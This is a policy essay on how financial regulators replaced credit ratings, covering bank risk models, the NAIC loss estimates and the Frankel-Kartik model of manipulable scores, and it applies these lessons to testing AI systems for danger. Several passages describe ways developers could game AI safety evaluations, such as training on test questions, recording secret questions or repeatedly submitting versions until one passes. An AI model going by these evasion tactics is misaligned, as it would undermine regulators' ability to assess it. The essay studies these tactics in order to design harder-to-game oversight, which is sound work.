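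American bank regulators needed several replacements for credit ratings. For example, the OCC (2012) removed ratings from its definition of "investment grade". A bank deciding whether it may buy a bond must now conclude for itself that the issuer can meet its commitments over the bond's expected life. It may still consult ratings, but a rating alone is not enough.

For capital requirements, the US rules of 2013 gave all ordinary company debt a risk weight of 100%. A bank needs $8 million of capital against $100 million of bonds whether the company is one of the safest in the country or close to default. This removes the cliff effects and the reason to shop for ratings, but it also brings back the weakness of Basel I, which encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers.

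For securitised debt, the regulators wrote a formula based on the capital that the underlying loans would need, the range of losses that the tranche absorbs, and the share of loans that are seriously late or in default. For example, a pool of ordinary mortgages might need 4% capital, and one tranche might absorb losses between 5% and 10% of the pool. A bank holding $100 million of that tranche needs about $22 million of capital if no loans are seriously late or in default, and about $96 million if a tenth are. Under the Basel II weights, the same holding would have needed $8 million with a BBB rating.

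This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so an arranger cannot shop for a lenient grader. But the formula cannot distinguish careful lending from careless lending until borrowers fall behind. Two new pools with no late payments get the same treatment even if only one lender checked its borrowers' incomes. This gives an arranger a reason to fill pools with the riskiest loans that still qualify for the 4% requirement.

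The OCC had doubts about a complete ban. Its acting head, John Walsh, was talking to members of Congress about allowing limited use of ratings again, according to *OCC seeking change to rating ban in Dodd-Frank, reveals Walsh*. The ban covered only federal agencies, so state insurance regulators could still rely on private letter ratings.

An AI law without grades might require developers to establish that a system is safe enough before releasing it. No certificate would then have a regulatory licence. But the developer would decide what "safe enough" means for a particular system, unless the law named someone else to do so.

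### Why Basel III kept ratings

The Basel Committee also tried to do without ratings. In December 2014 it proposed to set the weight for a company loan from the company's revenue and debt, and the weight for a loan to a bank from that bank's capital and bad loans. Many respondents thought that two ratios were a poor substitute for a full analysis and that removing ratings completely was unnecessary. A year later the Committee brought ratings back, and it kept them in the final Basel III standards of 2017.

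The final version also requires a bank to do its own analysis of a rated borrower. If the bank finds more risk than the rating implies, it must use at least the next higher weight. A favourable analysis never lowers the weight. For example, a company rated BBB has a weight of 75%, so a $100 million loan needs $6 million of capital. If the bank finds that the company is riskier than its rating implies, the weight rises to 100% and the requirement to $8 million.

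This one-way rule prevents banks from using their own analysis to reduce capital. But it also means that a bank gets no capital benefit from careful analysis, and in this example an unfavorable finding would require it to hold $2 million more capital. The check therefore depends on supervisors who can tell a real analysis from a token one.

The Committee gave countries that ban ratings a separate method. Their banks can apply a weight of 65% to companies that they judge investment grade and that have securities listed on an exchange, and 100% to most others. The bank that benefits from the lower weight also decides whether the borrower qualifies for it.

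### Banks that grade their own loans

Basel II had already given banks much more freedom than this by letting them use their own models. A formula turned a bank's estimate of each borrower's probability of default into a capital requirement. The bank usually knew the borrower better than a rating agency did, but it also gained from a low estimate.

Germany offers an unusually good test of how banks used this freedom, because from 2007 supervisors there approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. Two banks could therefore estimate the same borrower's probability of default in the same year, with only one bank's estimate affecting its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such estimates and found that banks systematically underreported risk.

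The detailed figures are in an earlier version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021). For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with lower estimates and had similar or higher losses on them. If the banks had used actual default rates in the capital formula, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

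The underreporting was greatest for the safest borrowers. The formula is steepest for them, so a small cut in their estimated risk saves the most capital. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower risk than other banks did for the same company.

Estimates for loans already on the books hardly changed when supervisors approved a model, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates. But the estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 and 1 point larger in 2010. Bankers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower once these raised the capital requirement, which could make a model less accurate even if nobody changed it.

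*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares the risk estimates that different US banks reported for the same large loans. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky or opaque loans. The pattern held after allowing for lasting differences between banks, so consistent optimism at some banks does not fully explain it. Risk estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in their loans' interest rates, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of the estimates.

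The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), covers fifteen banks and puts the largest effect on a typical loan's risk-weighted assets at 33%. The slides with the same title put it at up to 20%.

Basel III sets a floor that limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using optimistic models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If the standardised approach would require $8 billion of capital and the bank's models only $4 billion, the bank needs $5.8 billion. In countries that use ratings in the standardised approach, the floor partly restores the rating agencies' influence.

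Floors have drawbacks too. In a model by Colliard, banks that hit the floor lend less, so interest rates rise and other banks gain more from adopting optimistic models. He suggests penalising banks that reported low risk and then suffered abnormal losses. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, instead favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum of capital for all assets regardless of risk. Banks can't lower this minimum by underreporting risk, but it again treats safe and risky loans alike.

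AI developers are in a similar position when they use their own tests to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. The German results suggest that the tests may become less sensitive without anyone falsifying a result, for example because staff stop adding tasks that the model might pass. Plosser and Santos mention an old result about self-reporting, that the expected penalty for a false report must exceed the cost of an honest one. If an honest report would cost a developer $50 million by delaying a release, and the regulator would discover a false one 10% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which at the same detection rate is enough only if an honest report would cost less than $100,000.

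### Estimates that the regulator buys

When the NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities, it hired investment firms to estimate losses instead of relying on the insurers' own models. For the end of 2009, PIMCO estimated the loss on every residential mortgage security that insurers held, and a year later BlackRock did the same for commercial ones. Because the NAIC chose the firms, insurers could not pick their own estimator and issuers could not shop for a better estimate.

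Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) studied the results in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*. PIMCO and BlackRock were large investors themselves, but in a fuller version of the paper, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) report no unusual link between the firms' estimates and their own holdings or trades. The change of grader seems to have worked reasonably well, but the problem was how the NAIC converted the new estimates into capital requirements.

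The new rule compares the expected loss with the loss that the insurer has already recorded. Suppose PIMCO expects a security with a face value of $100 million to lose $12 million, and therefore values it at $88 million. The requirement then depends on the value in the insurer's accounts:

| Value in the accounts | Excess over PIMCO's value | Capital rate | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88m | none | 0.4% | $0.35m |
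| $90m | 2.2% | 1.3% | $1.17m |
| $91m | 3.3% | 4.6% | $4.19m |

After the crash, most insurers had already written these securities down far enough to qualify for the lowest rate. But capital is supposed to cover losses beyond the expected ones. If the security in the example has an even chance of losing nothing or $24 million, its expected loss is $12 million. An insurer that values it at $88 million could still lose another $12 million, but would have to hold only $350,000 of capital against it.

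Becker and Opp report in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, when the old system would have required $19.36 billion. Insurers also became less likely to sell a mortgage security after a downgrade, while their response to downgrades of other bonds did not change in the same way. The share of their rated mortgage securities below investment grade rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share for their other bonds stayed at about 5%.

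Some of this relief was probably useful. Under the old rule, the downgrades would have roughly quadrupled the capital required for mortgage securities in 2009, when insurers could hardly raise new money. Many insurers would have had to sell into a falling market. Relief for the securities they already owned would have been enough to prevent this, but the NAIC also applied the new rule to later purchases. Insurers' share of newly issued mortgage securities below investment grade then rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to their share of safer ones. The amounts were modest because arrangers issued few such securities after the crisis.

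The cliff effects also remained. As the table shows, a $1 million difference in an insurer's accounts could more than triple its requirement. Becker and colleagues found that life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security just above a cutoff than one just below it.

Large life insurers benefited most from the reform. They may have lobbied for it, but their gains don't prove this, because they also held many of the affected securities. The NAIC gave similar relief to CLOs bought at a discount and withdrew it in 2019, according to *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization*.

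A government that hired one evaluator to test every leading AI model would likewise end rating shopping. But any gap in that evaluator's tests would affect every release, because no second evaluator would be looking for what the first one missed. Developers that could no longer influence the test would also have more reason to lobby over the cutoff. If the government based the cutoff on average harm in ordinary use, it could repeat the NAIC's mistake, since a model can cause little harm on average and still do enormous damage in a rare case.

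### Slopes and random cutoffs

Another approach is to keep the grade but make each point worth less. In the earlier bunching example, reaching 70 was worth $5 million, raising a score by x points cost $100,000 × x²/2, and applicants up to 10 points short raised their scores to exactly 70. Now suppose the benefit rises evenly from nothing at 60 to $5 million at 80, so each point is worth $250,000. Applicants raise their scores until another point would cost more than that, which happens after 2.5 points. Nearly every applicant who starts between 60 and 77.5 adds 2.5 points and spends $312,500 to do so.

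| Starting score | Spending with a cutoff at 70 | Spending with a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | $4.05m | $0.31m |
| 65 | $1.25m | $0.31m |
| 69 | $0.05m | $0.31m |
| 75 | none | $0.31m |

With the slope, scores no longer pile up at 70, and applicants just below 70 no longer spend desperately to reach it. The slope also gives the applicant at 75 a reason to improve, which the cutoff did not. But more applicants now have a small reason to game or dispute the score, as happened on a larger scale when life insurers' six capital categories became twenty.

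Capital requirements can easily rise gradually as ratings fall, but the release of an AI system looks like a yes-or-no decision. Regulators could still vary the conditions of a release. A system with a middling score might go first to a limited number of customers, or have to run with stricter monitoring, and a better score would relax these conditions step by step, though each step would still be a small cutoff. This approach works for common faults that limited use would reveal, but it offers less protection against a system that could help one user build a weapon, since that user might be among the first customers.

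If a decision must be yes or no, a random cutoff has the same effect on incentives as a slope. Suppose the regulator picks the cutoff after the test, with every value between 60 and 80 equally likely. Each extra point in that range then raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points, which is worth $250,000 on average, as before. But two identical systems could get different results, and a court might well call that arbitrary. A random choice of tests is easier to defend. A regulator with ten tests could publish descriptions of all of them and run three chosen at random, so a developer would have to prepare for all ten.

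### Giving less weight to a score that people can game

Gaming makes a score less accurate mainly because some applicants are much better at it than others. If every applicant added 2.5 points, the regulator could subtract 2.5 points. Because the amount varies, a high score may mean either a good product or an applicant who is skilled at gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight a decision-maker should put on such a score.

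In their model, the score is the applicant's true quality plus a boost from gaming. The boost is the applicant's gaming ability multiplied by the weight the decision-maker puts on the score, because applicants game a score more when it matters more. The decision-maker starts from the average quality of all applicants and moves towards the applicant's score in proportion to that weight.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of AI developer. Half have systems with a true safety of 80 and half have systems with a true safety of 60. In each group, half never game the test, and the other half would add 20 points if the regulator put full weight on the score. With a weight of 0.5, they would add 10. The regulator knows these averages but cannot see who is gaming:

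| Weight on the score | Points added by gaming | Score of honest developer, true safety 80 | Score of gaming developer, true safety 60 | Typical error in the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 10.0 |
| 0.59 | 11.8 | 80 | 71.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.68 | 13.6 | 80 | 73.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 10.0 |

If the regulator gives the score full weight, the honest developer of a safe system and the gaming developer of an unsafe one both score 80, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. If it gives the score no weight, nobody games, but the regulator treats everyone as average. The typical error is 10 points in both cases.

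A regulator that kept adjusting the weight to fit the latest data would settle at 0.68, where the weight matches how well scores predict safety. The best weight is lower, at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the weight that fits the data is too high. Lowering it slightly from 0.68 barely worsens how well the regulator uses the scores, but it reduces gaming and so makes the scores more informative.

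Once the regulator uses a weight of 0.59, developers game less and the scores become more reliable. A statistician would then recommend a weight of 0.74, but if the regulator adopts it, gaming increases again. The regulator therefore has to commit to the lower weight in advance, perhaps by writing it into a rule that is slow to change.

In this example, not taking scores at face value reduces the typical error from 10 points to 5.6, and the commitment reduces it by only another 0.2. That gain can be much larger when the applicants with the worst products are also the best at gaming, which is plausible for careless AI developers.

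Frankel and Kartik derive this result by assuming that gaming produces nothing useful. If some of the effort makes systems safer, the regulator may want a higher weight to encourage it. They also consider only rules in which the outcome changes by the same amount for each point, which excludes a pass mark. Finally, they assume that only the regulator's decisions matter to developers. If customers and investors also reward the score, developers will game it whatever the regulator does.

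When a rule uses several measures, Frankel and Kartik recommend reducing the weight most on those easiest to manipulate. For a credit score, this would mean relying more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using this month. For an AI system, it might mean relying less on a public benchmark and more on the developer's internal incident records, provided the developer cannot edit them.

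### Several tests and new questions

Averaging several tests does not prevent gaming, because applicants concentrate on whichever test is cheapest to raise. Suppose a developer is five points short on each of two tests. Raising the score by x points costs $25,000 × x²/2 on the first, which is easy to game, and $100,000 × x²/2 on the second. If only the average counts, the developer can gain the ten points most cheaply by adding eight on the first test and two on the second, for $1 million. If each test has its own cutoff, the developer has to add five points on both, for about $1.56 million, because extra points on the first test no longer make up for a shortfall on the second.

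Separate cutoffs are harder for honest applicants to meet, though. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 59% chance of passing all five. Tests that reward opposite behavior, like China's two refusal tests, may need fewer cutoffs, because the easiest way to game one worsens the result on the other.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a system on them, but the test becomes less secret each time someone takes it. If the test runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record the questions. Even if it sees only a pass or fail result, it can use that to help it choose which version to submit next. A regulator therefore has to replace the questions regularly, and it can learn something from doing so.

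Suppose a system scores 96% on 1,000 old questions and 91% on 1,000 new ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is unlikely to be luck. Either the new questions are harder or the system has benefited from preparation for the old ones. To find out which, the regulator can give both sets to an older model whose developer could not have seen either. If that model scores the same on both, the new questions are probably no harder.

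Secrecy makes decisions harder to challenge. Medicare insurers won several lawsuits because they could examine the measures and the disputed phone calls. A developer that fails a secret test cannot tell whether its system is unsafe or a question was faulty. The regulator could let an independent panel review disputed questions in private, or publish each set of questions after retiring it. Either would cost money, and writing good questions about biological weapons takes experts who are already scarce.

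### Scores that open an inquiry

In all these designs, the score still determines the outcome. A regulator could instead use the score to choose which cases to examine. A bad score would then lead to an inquiry rather than block a release, and a good score would not guarantee permission. The NAIC's new power to contest private ratings is a version of this.

Suppose developers submit 100 systems a year and ten are dangerous. A test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones, so it flags nine of each. If a flag blocked release, nine safe systems would stay off the market. If it opened an inquiry instead, officials would examine all 18 flagged systems and could clear the nine safe ones. At six weeks each, the inquiries would occupy two teams for about a year.

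The test also misses one dangerous system. Officials can find it only by examining some of the 82 systems that passed. If they choose 10% of those at random, they do eight more inquiries and have a 10% chance of including the dangerous one.

Developers will try to avoid an inquiry, so this rule still has a cutoff. If an inquiry delays a release by six weeks and each week is worth $3 million, a score just good enough to avoid it is worth $18 million. Random inquiries into systems that passed reduce this value only in proportion to their rate, so a 10% rate lowers it to $16.2 million. More importantly, a good score no longer rules out an inquiry, and officials could still ask a developer that trained its system on the test for its training records.

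Officials who rely on judgment may delay a useful system because nobody will blame them for benefits the public never saw, or approve a dangerous one because the developer is powerful. In their 2025 review, Behn and colleagues note that national bank regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. AI regulators would face the same pressure, probably more strongly, if a foreign competitor were about to release a similar model. A sharp cutoff would protect officials from some of this pressure.

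A deadline would limit delay, but the law must then specify what happens if officials miss it. If the developer may go ahead, a large number of complicated applications could overwhelm officials and let dangerous systems through. If the developer must keep waiting, officials have little reason to hurry. The NAIC's growing backlog of private ratings suggests that an understaffed regulator will often miss its deadlines.

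Developers could also technically comply with such a rule while leaving little for the test to find. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva warn that badly designed requirements for outside assessment may protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which requires yearly bias audits but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. It also sets no pass mark and does not require an investigation after a bad result, so an employer that publishes one has still met the audit requirement.
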